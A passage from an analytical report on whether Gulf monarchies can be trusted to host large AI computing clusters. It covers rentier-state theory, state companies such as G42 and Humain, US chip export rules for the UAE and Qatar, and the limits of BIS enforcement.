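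It is harder to tell how independent their managers are. Humain's first chief executive, Tareq Amin, came from the digital arm of the national oil company, Saudi Aramco, which has long supplied capable managers to other parts of the Saudi state. But while SABIC's first chairman was the minister of industry, G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. His protection may keep other officials from interfering in G42, but it is unlikely to keep out the security services he oversees.

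They have done the least to show that they meet the profit condition. SABIC sold bulk chemicals on a world market, so its costs and prices were easy to compare with its rivals'. The OECD report contrasts SABIC, which grew gradually, with a newer kind of Gulf state company that enters fields where the country has no obvious advantage. Its main example is Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi investor that backs G42. In 2013 Mubadala still relied on regular injections of government money, and most of its reported profit seemed to come from a subsidiary that imported cheap gas.

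G42 and Humain look more like Mubadala than like the early SABIC. G42 has interests in health care and space as well as computing, and Humain develops Arabic models alongside its data centres. Humain also chose a contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus less than a year and a half after its launch. At that age, SABIC would still have been studying its projects.

There are reasons to expect the two companies to do better than Petromin. SABIC worked with foreign partners on most of its early plants, and G42 similarly has Microsoft on its board. Poor work also shows quickly in the business of renting out computing, because customers notice when their servers stop. But neither company has finished its largest sites, so their record is too short to show whether they are well run.

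### Kuwait's parliament and Abu Dhabi's freedom from one

Kuwait has as much oil money as its neighbours but has not become an AI hub on anything like the Emirati scale. Michael Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2014) offers an explanation for the wider difference between Kuwait and the UAE. In both countries the state employs most working citizens, while foreigners fill most private jobs. Ordinary citizens therefore gain little when private business grows, and would usually prefer that the oil money go to public salaries. Kuwaiti citizens elected a parliament that could force out ministers, and it defended their salaries and obstructed projects that mainly helped business. The UAE's rulers, many of whom have large business interests, faced no such parliament and could pursue growth with foreign labour.

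Herb traces much of this to the early 1960s. Iraq claimed Kuwait as soon as Kuwait became independent in 1961. The emir wanted his people's support, so he agreed to a constitution with an elected assembly. Rulers in what became the UAE faced no such threat.

The two countries' airlines illustrate the result. According to the OECD report, Kuwait's parliament refused to approve Kuwait Airways' accounts from 2004 and blocked the purchase of new aircraft in 2007. The airline ended up with about 5,000 employees for 10 to 12 working planes, or more than 400 per plane, compared with about 70 at Jazeera, a private Kuwaiti airline. Dubai's state-owned Emirates was consistently profitable. It had a clear commercial mandate and little duty to employ citizens, who made up about 1,300 of its 39,000 staff in 2011.

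The difference has also affected foreign partners. In 2008 Kuwait cancelled a petrochemical venture with Dow worth about $17 billion after objections in parliament, and it later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. An American developer could reasonably conclude that Abu Dhabi is the safer place to sign a long contract.

However, the Kuwaiti deputies were also practising oversight when they alleged corruption at the airline and questioned whether the Dow deal was worth the money. A similar parliament in Abu Dhabi could question the AI campus, and could perhaps stop it. So some of the conditions that make the UAE a dependable business partner are the ones that rentier theorists criticise. This trade-off need not hold everywhere. In Herb's account, it arises because most voters work for the state, and voters with private jobs and tax bills would have more reason to want both growth and scrutiny.

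Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the next year the government passed a public borrowing law that deputies had held up for years. That fits Herb's argument, though it is too early to say whether Kuwait will now develop as the UAE did.

### Late rentierism and the national AI strategies

The classic rentier state collected oil money and handed it out. In *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), the political scientist Matthew Gray argues that this no longer describes the wealthy Gulf monarchies well. They still live on rents, and their rulers still keep power to themselves. But they have opened much of their economies to the world, adopted active development policies and built state companies that are meant to compete. Gray also describes their governments as responsive, in that they pay attention to what citizens want without letting them vote on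 it. Such a state has reason to care about its reputation abroad, because it wants investors, skilled migrants and eventually an income that does not come from oil.

The Gulf's AI strategies fit this description closely. The UAE appointed an AI minister in 2017 and opened a graduate AI university in 2019. The first of the eight objectives in its national strategy for 2031 is to build a reputation as an AI destination, and the last is to ensure strong governance and effective regulation. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims to put the kingdom among the top 15 countries in AI and to train 20,000 specialists by 2030. Qatar published a strategy in 2019, and in 2024 it announced incentives worth 9 billion riyals (about $2.5 billion) for technology including AI.

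Selling infrastructure is now a large part of the Emirati plan. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) reported that the UAE wanted to build the infrastructure that the most advanced models and chips run on, rather than try to match the United States in making them. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati wrote that the country wanted to be where its whole region rents computing power, but called this the most ambitious bet the UAE had ever made and the one "most likely to fail".

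The UAE's own models have had a mixed reception. In DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026), researchers said that results from Jais were surprisingly poor, and others said that developers had overstated the performance of a newer Emirati model, K2 Think. A host doesn't need to build good models, but it does need people who can run and secure a very large cluster. DW describes the UAE as still relying heavily on foreign expertise.

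Late rentierism corrects the older theory on competence and openness to foreign business, but Gray does not claim that it makes rulers more accountable. Gray's later chapter, *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States*, argues that state capitalism and elite networks have strengthened the Gulf regimes and impede political reform, and that rents still free the regimes from answering to the public.

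### The argument from reputation

Gulf governments and companies say that they can be trusted with American technology, and their business plans give a reason to believe them. A country that hopes to make its money by renting out computers needs customers to trust it with their data. If it were caught stealing from one, it would probably lose the others too. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced that Microsoft's investment would come with a binding security agreement, including assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2026 Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

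The UAE has also moved away from Chinese suppliers. G42's Peng Xiao told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the company could not work with both the American and Chinese sides, and G42 began removing Chinese equipment. DW, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that the UAE cut all its AI ties with China that year. Giving up suppliers is better evidence of reliability than a promise because it requires a sacrifice. But Washington had been pressing G42 to make the change, so fear of losing American chips may explain the decision better than concern for the company's reputation.

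A host that cares only about money should not abuse a tenant's trust if it expects to lose more than it would gain. Its expected loss is the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of the future business it would lose if discovered. If that business is worth $20 billion and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected loss is $2 billion, which would deter an abuse worth $1 billion but not one worth $5 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and the value of future business depends on how profitable hosting turns out to be.

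If the host cut off a tenant's power or seized its chips, everybody would know within hours, so the probability of detection, p, would be close to 1. If the host copied the tenant's model weights, the originals would stay in place and the tenant might never find out. Reputation should therefore protect tenants well against open expropriation but much less well against secret copying.

It also protects only the people whose trust the host needs. An Indian company that runs a customer-service model in Abu Dhabi wants its own data kept safe, but it has little commercial reason to leave if police elsewhere in the country are using state-owned chips to watch Emiratis, or if nobody has tested a neighbouring tenant's model for dangerous capabilities.

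Concern for reputation can make a government less open. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the impact of Iranian drone strikes in 2026. Governments at war often have military reasons for doing this, so the evidence does not prove how Emirati authorities would handle a break-in at a data centre. Still, a country that markets itself as a safe place for other people's computers would have a motive to keep a break-in quiet. The affected tenant would be harder to mislead than the public if it kept its own records of who had access.

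### Why the war did not end the plans

*From Crude to Compute* (Soliman 2025) makes the broader case for the Gulf as a "trusted AI node" tied to the United States. It estimates that the six Gulf monarchies could take 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. Mohammed Soliman argues that both sides have a reason to keep to an agreement, because the United States needs Gulf energy and capital to expand and the Gulf states need American chips and skilled people. Soliman advocates this partnership. The General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm, supported the report, and he is a director of the advisory firm McLarty Associates. He has since written *Emirates of AI* (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

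Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, an early test of Soliman's case for the Gulf as a host. In May, he argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that the attacks had left the region's advantages in capital, energy and geography intact.

Soliman argues that sovereign funds invest for decades and regard AI as a national project, so they will not leave after an attack, though a private investor might. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. The comparison explains why the owners would stay, but it applies less to tenants such as OpenAI, which could run its models in Texas. Soliman reports that some of the big American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended, but he also notes that Gulf states often provide the capital for these projects,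 which reduces the Americans' risk.

He says the Gulf has the cheapest and most abundant energy in the world, but concedes that Iranian attacks on power plants could change this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model suggests that cheap power matters less than he thinks and that delays, which war causes, matter more.

The geographical argument concerns latency, the time a request takes to reach a server and come back. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf and 13,000 from Virginia, so a round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds to the Gulf and at least 130 to Virginia. Soliman puts the practical figures at 25 to 40 milliseconds for the Gulf and 150 to 200 for Virginia. The difference matters for live speech and for software that makes many short requests in a row, but hardly anyone would notice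 it when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer. A data centre in India would be closer to Indian users than one in Abu Dhabi.

So far he has been right that the plans would survive. The investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead. In July the United States made it easier to export AI chips to the UAE (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026). According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the UAE and Qatar deepened their cooperation with Washington in November.

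The Gulf's reliability is also relative, since the United States has political risks too. An article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026), suggested that turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. However, Gulf sites that depend on American chips are still exposed to American political risk.

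The Gulf governments' persistence shows that they are committed to hosting AI. It is weaker evidence that placing AI computing there is a sound decision for anyone else, since a state that treats AI as a national priority might continue a project even if it was losing money.

### Performing well for the ruler and disclosing little to anyone else

Even if Hertog is right, his findings may not help with oversight. Good Authority's *Can there be good Middle Eastern state owned enterprises* takes the more hopeful view that SABIC, the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat and others succeeded by adopting private-sector practices, such as professional boards, which also made them more transparent and accountable. Amico (2017) likewise finds that some Arab state companies use private governance models, while those run as an extension of the public sector still underperform.

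But good management and disclosure do not always go together. The OECD report says that some successful Gulf companies have unorthodox practices on disclosure and board independence. In 2013 Emirates published audited accounts but had no corporate board as such. The report suggests that conventional governance may not determine success in the Gulf.

Saudi Aramco is an even clearer case. People in the oil industry have long regarded it as one of the best-run national oil companies. Yet for about four decades after the state took it over, outsiders could not read its detailed accounts. Hertog wrote in 2008 that it was accountable "most of all to the king", and he credited much of its success to the king's protection. Aramco disclosed its accounts in 2019, when it wanted to sell bonds and then shares.

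Outside investors could have a similar effect on the AI companies. One G42 business, Presight, has been listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since 2023 and has to publish accounts. Humain is seeking outside investors, which could push it to do the same. Investors might learn of a security breach if it was large enough to affect profits, but they have little reason to ask whether a tenant's model is dangerous or how the state uses its own chips.

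A capable host makes some kinds of oversight easier. An American official checking an export licence needs an accurate list of the chips and records of who has used them, and a well-run company is more likely to have both. Its managers can also act quickly if the ruler wants the company to comply. But if the ruler wanted concealment, they could be just as effective at that, and an inspector would find it harder to detect than at a disorganised company.

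A ruler can also take a very long time to correct a bad company. Petromin was struggling by the early 1970s. In 1979 the press reported that Italy's state oil company had agreed to pay a $115 million commission on a contract with Petromin, part of it to Saudi officials. The affair became a political scandal in Italy, but Petromin's governor kept his job until 1986, and Saudi Arabia did not formally dissolve the agency until 2005.

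## The case that American export licences keep control

No outsider could force the Saudi government to replace Petromin's governor. A Gulf state with an AI cluster is more exposed to outside pressure because it has to keep buying the most valuable parts from the United States. American officials who favour large chip sales to the Gulf argue that this dependence gives Washington enough control, whatever kind of government the host has.

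Supporters of the licences also point out that American companies will run most of the chips and must obey American law wherever they operate. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce said the Abu Dhabi campus's computing was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Local companies get the remainder on condition that they keep it secure. On this view, it matters little whether the host holds elections, because its politics do not determine who uses the chips.

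Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Washington could ask the UAE and Saudi Arabia for concessions in return for the high-end chips they want. Only the United States can currently supply these chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the volume and quality of what Chinese firms can produce. The Trump administration has also argued that blanket restrictions on sales could push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

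These two arguments are in tension. If Chinese companies could easily supply substitutes for American chips, Washington could not demand much in return for its own, and if they could not, refusing a sale would carry little risk. Both arguments can still be partly true, because Chinese chips may be good enough to run many finished models but a poor choice for training a frontier model. In that case, American leverage is strongest over the most ambitious projects.

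### What a licence allows Washington to do

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A shipment may need a licence because of what it contains, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Countries in the D groups face extra restrictions because of concerns such as missiles or chemical weapons. Group A:5 consists mostly of close partners.

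An exporter that needs a licence applies before shipping and names the ultimate consignee (the company that will receive the goods) and the end users. Officials can refuse, approve a smaller quantity or set conditions, such as who may enter the building. An exporter that breaks the conditions risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its right to export. If BIS exempts a buyer from licensing, it can no longer examine sales to that buyer in advance and refuse them. It may also lose the conditions, unless another agreement contains them.

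Washington restricted advanced chip sales to China in 2022. A year later it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries because it feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Large shipments to any of the three petrostates then needed individual approval.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

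In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set limits in advance on AI chip exports to the whole world. The rule divided countries into three tiers: close allies had almost unlimited access, countries such as China had none, and most others could buy limited quantities. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, the middle tier included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE.

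The basic allowance for a middle-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, over three years. According to an article in Lawfare, the rule also offered less restrictive routes. A company that met the rule's security standards could deploy far more chips, but American cloud companies that took this route could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country.

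That ratio addressed a risk that individual licences handle badly. An official reviewing one shipment to Abu Dhabi can ask whether that shipment is safe, but has no obvious occasion to ask whether too much of the world's frontier computing is ending up under one government. The rule also covered exports of some model weights, so it applied to models that American companies would run abroad as well as to hardware.

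The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* that the rule was too bureaucratic and that the agencies lacked the resources to implement it. It had also annoyed friendly governments. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* points out that the rule restricted sales to Estonia and Poland, both democratic allies.

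More than a year later, BIS had neither replaced the old rule nor fully removed it from its regulations. The text still required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS had announced that it would enforce this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other places under an American arms embargo. Much of today's control over chips therefore depends on enforcement guidance, which officials can change more easily than a regulation.

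### The May 2025 framework and the first approvals

Days after withdrawing the rule, the administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE. Neither government has published the full text, and the best-known numbers come from leaks. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a possible deal for the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

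At the Saudi ratio of 320 chips per megawatt, one year's quota would fill about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, more than Stargate UAE's total. G42's share alone would be 100,000 chips a year, twice the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allowance for the entire country. This comparison makes the old rule look stricter than it was, because G42 could have applied for approval under it and bought more. The clearer difference is that the old rule publicly set out what an approved company had to do.

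The public did not learn much about the conditions. Fortune reported that the national security terms were unclear and that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would fully separate from China. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration itself might not yet have decided some of the crucial terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, officials and legislators who opposed the deal complained that Washington had raised an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 without asking for stronger security.

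The UAE also promised to match its AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that future rounds of licences would depend on how those investments went. This gives Washington more leverage over the UAE, but it could also weaken oversight, because officials would have a reason not to punish a security lapse at a company whose owners are financing data centres in Texas.

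BIS was cautious with the first chips for Gulf-owned companies. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That was about a third of G42's reported annual share and 6 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain planned to buy. Small approvals make sense if the aim is control, because officials can see how a company handles one batch before they allow the next.

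The UAE soon received something much larger. G42's Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. That section had still not opened by July. BIS changed the rules even though it could have learned only from G42's smaller sites, not from a large cluster in operation.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, and into A:5. The Federal Register text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also makes it easier to sell the country some military items, satellites and drone equipment.

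BIS does not normally enforce its chip licence requirement for countries in Country Group A:5. It kept the requirement for the UAE, then exempted a list of recipients. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as an approval framework specific to each entity.

| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? | End date in the rule |
|---|---|---|
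| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| The investment fund MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

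The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. Lawyers at Skadden therefore advise exporters to check recipients carefully. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, call the rule a meaningful liberalisation with some limits on chips. One limit may affect Khazna, the data-centre company that G42 mostly owns. The rule covers all subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but for G42 it names only G42 Cloud and Core42. On a plain reading, chips delivered to Khazna as the ultimate consignee would still need a licence.

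The list controls who may receive the hardware but not whose models run on it. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list but could in principle run its models on chips that Amazon or Google had imported.

The exemption for government agencies fits least well with the case for American control, which depends on American companies running most of the chips and on conditions binding everyone else. An Emirati ministry is not an American company, yet the rule doesn't limit how many chips it can receive. A supplier no longer needs a licence from BIS to provide a security agency with advanced chips for surveillance. BIS has been able to consider human rights when it reviews licence applications, but without an application it has no routine occasion to do so.

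Being on the list does not override the prohibitions on particular uses and users elsewhere in the regulations. These cover weapons of mass destruction and many blacklisted companies, but not domestic surveillance as such.

An application normally lets officials decide whether a sale is wise, but BIS has announced that it intends to look favourably on any application "involving" MGX for chips and servers. BIS can still refuse one, though an official who wanted to do so would have to explain why the sale was an exception to a published policy, unlike an official reviewing an ordinary application.

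### How a company joins the list

Any company in the UAE, including the local arm of an American one, can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce has to decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company.

The Defense and Energy departments can normally review licence applications, but the rule gives them no role here. Their absence matters because Fortune reported doubts at the Pentagon. The deadline is also short. BIS could put a company permanently on the exempt list in half the 62 days it took, on average, to process a single licence application in 2025.

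BIS expects the new exceptions to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, or 25 hours of paperwork and $950. These savings are a very poor measure of the importance of the licensing decisions, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

Exporters still have to keep records, and many have to report shipments to the government electronically. BIS can use this information to investigate a sale after the chips have left. In practice, the exporter now decides whether a sale qualifies, and BIS may find a mistake only later.

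### Why Washington relaxed the rules

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mainly military and commercial reasons for the change. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a formal American designation, and had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It had also reaffirmed its investment promises. BIS added that the UAE was committed to preventing the misuse of American technology, and in the rule itself it praised the country's export controls.

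Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the upgrade to the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate.

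The United States may have gained an ally's help against Iran, and governments often value help in a war more than a stricter audit. But that help is poor evidence that G42 can protect model weights. If the United States rewards military support with easier access to chips, the level of control over AI will vary with events unrelated to AI.

### G42's deadline in April 2027

The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status, but the rule does not define that phrase.

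G42 appears to take it seriously. In September, Bloomberg reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Setting up a new company in the United States was another option. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale was public at the start of December, with four months left.

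Much depends on what BIS accepts as "American". A Delaware holding company could be sued in American courts, but the same managers could keep running the business from the same offices in Abu Dhabi. An American majority owner would have more power, since it could replace the board and demand the company's records. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake have already invested in G42, but neither controls it. Even a majority owner would need Emirati permission to enter and leave the country.

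TNW goes too far in arguing that ownership is attractive because it turns a licence into a property right that needs no renewal. OpenAI and Oracle can import chips without a licence because BIS put them on a list, and BIS could remove them. American ownership would give G42 a better claim to a place on that list with no end date, which is valuable but still depends on Washington.

The deadline may not be firm, because BIS can extend the exemption and G42 can apply for approval under the 30-day procedure even if it remains Emirati. If the exemption lapsed, suppliers would need to seek licences for new shipments, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. G42 therefore has a reason to import as many chips as it can before April. The annual quota might limit this if it is still in force, but the July rule contains no number.

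### Security terms in public and in private

The November 2026 agreement with Qatar, which sets a limit of 300,000 chips, is more conventional. The U.S. Department of Commerce said its terms on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks were similar to those of earlier deals in the region, so the Emirati and Saudi agreements probably cover similar subjects.

Physical access rules govern who can enter the halls where the chips are. They are meant to stop people from removing chips, connecting devices to them or copying stored data. Remote access rules govern who can log in, which is at least as important because a customer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Doha. Know-your-customer checks, which come from banking, require the operator to find out who its customers are and who owns them. Otherwise, a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

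Only the headings are public, not the requirements under them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a customer's ownership an operator must trace, how long it must keep login records, or whether BIS can inspect without warning. They also do not know the penalties for a breach, or whether any of these terms apply to chips owned by Emirati government agencies.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a site's defences would help an intruder. But a government can publish a standard without revealing those details, as the United States did in the Diffusion Rule. Without seeing the standard, a legislator who hears that G42 is complying cannot judge how demanding it is.

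More is known about one arrangement with G42. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture". American policymakers would use it to confirm that the use of G42-owned clusters in the UAE complied with export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said that other countries might adopt it. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 had already given Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW.

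This is the best evidence for the official case. A state company in an oil monarchy agreed to let a foreign government observe its computers, which is unexpected under the strong form of Prediction 2. It fits the weaker form, in which a host accepts the inspections it needs to get chips. But Helberg described the system's purpose and did not publish results from it. An American official might see a live record of every login or a monthly summary prepared by G42, which would be very different kinds of oversight.

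Helberg also said that G42 had cut its ties with China, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence. This careful answer was probably the most any official could honestly say about a private company's relationships abroad.

### What Pax Silica adds

Helberg hoped that countries in Pax Silica would copy G42's monitoring system. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth countries to sign its declaration, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. By the summer of 2026 the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan.

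NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* quotes the declaration, in which members "understand the importance of coordinating" their enforcement to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. A government can sign this without changing anything it does. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative as the best-placed group for this work, but acknowledges criticism that it is unfocused and not binding.

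In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further agreement under Pax Silica. According to Al-Monitor, it sets out a shared understanding of which AI technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposes five working groups. These groups might eventually agree on common rules for customer checks or inspections. Pax Silica gives nobody a right of entry, so for now an American official who wanted to enter a data centre in Doha would have to rely on the chip agreement and Qatari cooperation.

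### Whether BIS can enforce the terms

Defenders of the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal and critics of the Gulf deals agree that BIS has too few resources. Mittelsteadt used this to argue against a complicated worldwide rule. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described BIS as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, and used this to argue against relying on security promises. CEPA's conclusion is harder to avoid, because a government can drop a rule it cannot administer, but once it has approved hundreds of thousands of chips, somebody has to monitor them for years.

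Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave evidence of BIS's problems in a July letter to the officials in charge. Average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 percent fewer than its annual average between 2019 and 2023. Warren also cited a loss of about 20 percent of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, not BIS alone.

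Warren strongly opposes the administration's Gulf policy, and parts of the letter rely on anonymous accounts in the press. The processing figures are firmer because many of them come from BIS's annual reports. But slow licensing does not mean lax licensing, since chips cannot legally leave while an application is pending. Delays do annoy exporters and foreign governments, which creates pressure for exemptions like the one the UAE received.

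A more direct problem for the Gulf is the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies that face special restrictions for security reasons. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, but as of late July 2026 it had added none since October 2025. According to press reports that Warren cites, officials had held off listing more than 100 companies that the government had flagged as risks.

A know-your-customer rule might require an operator in Abu Dhabi to check every customer against the Entity List. If BIS knew about a Chinese customer's shell company but had not listed it, the operator could follow the rule and still rent chips to a buyer whom American officials wanted to exclude, unless another check caught it.

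BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. These officers visit buyers to check whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS has had only about a dozen of them abroad in recent years, and each usually covers several countries. An officer in the Gulf also has to watch trade in aircraft parts, electronics and many other goods that Iran or Russia might want.

Counting chips should be one of the easier parts of checking compliance. Nvidia's large GB300 systems hold 72 chips in a rack, so G42's first 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which a small team could count in a day or two. Qatar's 300,000 would fill about 4,200 racks if they came in the same format. A missing row of racks would be hard to hide from inspectors, but their visit would not reveal a customer using a false name. Finding one takes people who can read access records and trace company ownership.

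### Checking where the chips are

Software could take over some of the counting. One method sends a message from a trusted server to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that only that chip holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. Because of the same limit on signal speed that causes latency, each millisecond of waiting allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

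If a chip replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 60 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean smuggling or just a poor connection. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it in another machine near the server.

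Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips, including their location. Because the software is optional, an operator that is diverting chips would not install it, so it is most useful to honest operators that want to know whether a supplier or employee has moved any.

Some members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way of verifying their location and require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. A legal duty on the chipmaker would help BIS because it would not rely on the host or on an officer's visit, and it would also apply to buyers that no longer need a licence.

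Supporters of tighter controls have often tried to add chip measures to the annual defence act, because Congress passes it nearly every year and measures inside it are more likely to become law than separate bills. The Senate's version for 2026 contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before customers in China and other countries under an arms embargo. Negotiators removed it in December 2025. Since none of the three Gulf states is under such an embargo, the GAIN AI Act would have affected them mainly indirectly, through the supply of chips left for other buyers.

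Location checks would do little about remote use. A chip can stay in its approved data hall in Abu Dhabi and pass every check while a customer in Shenzhen uses it all day. Export law developed around goods that cross borders, and renting a computer from abroad does not always count as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control this kind of access, for example by requiring a licence before a foreign customer logs in. Officials would then review who uses the chips, which the case for American control assumes they can already do.

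## What the studies of oil and government show

American officials depend partly on the host government for information about a Gulf cluster, and rentier theory predicts that the government will share little. Since 2001, researchers have tested the theory on data from most of the world's countries. They have studied elections, press freedom, published statistics and treaty membership, but not AI. Some of these subjects are much more closely related to oversight than others.

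### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

The first large test was the 2001 study by Ross, which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Each state had a democracy score for every year, from 0 (least democratic) to 10. Ross used regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor when other factors stay the same. In simplified form, his equation was:

democracy score = a + b × (oil exports as a percentage of GDP) + effects of other factors

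GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The other factors included income per head, the Muslim share of the population and the country's score five years earlier. Ross also used oil figures from five years before the score, which makes it less likely that he mistook a result of dictatorship for a cause of it.

Ross's estimate of b was about −0.035, so a country's score fell by 0.035 points for each extra percentage point of oil exports relative to GDP. Kuwait's oil exports were equal to 46 percent of its GDP in 1995, and Ross calculated that a country with that much oil would lose about 1.5 points. That is a substantial loss, but much smaller than the difference between a dictatorship and a democracy.

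The estimated effect was also smaller in rich countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its income per head was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000, partly because the same oil would be a smaller share of a bigger economy. The three petrostates are now rich, so on this model more oil income would have little effect on their politics.

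Ross had more trouble showing why oil had this effect. When he took taxes into account, the effect shrank by only 17 percent. Government spending accounted for 7 percent and military spending for 6 percent. The tax result also faded when he allowed two or three years for taxes to act. These are rough measures, but they leave most of oil's apparent effect unexplained. This weakens the predictions about AI clusters, which rely more on the mechanisms than on the overall correlation.

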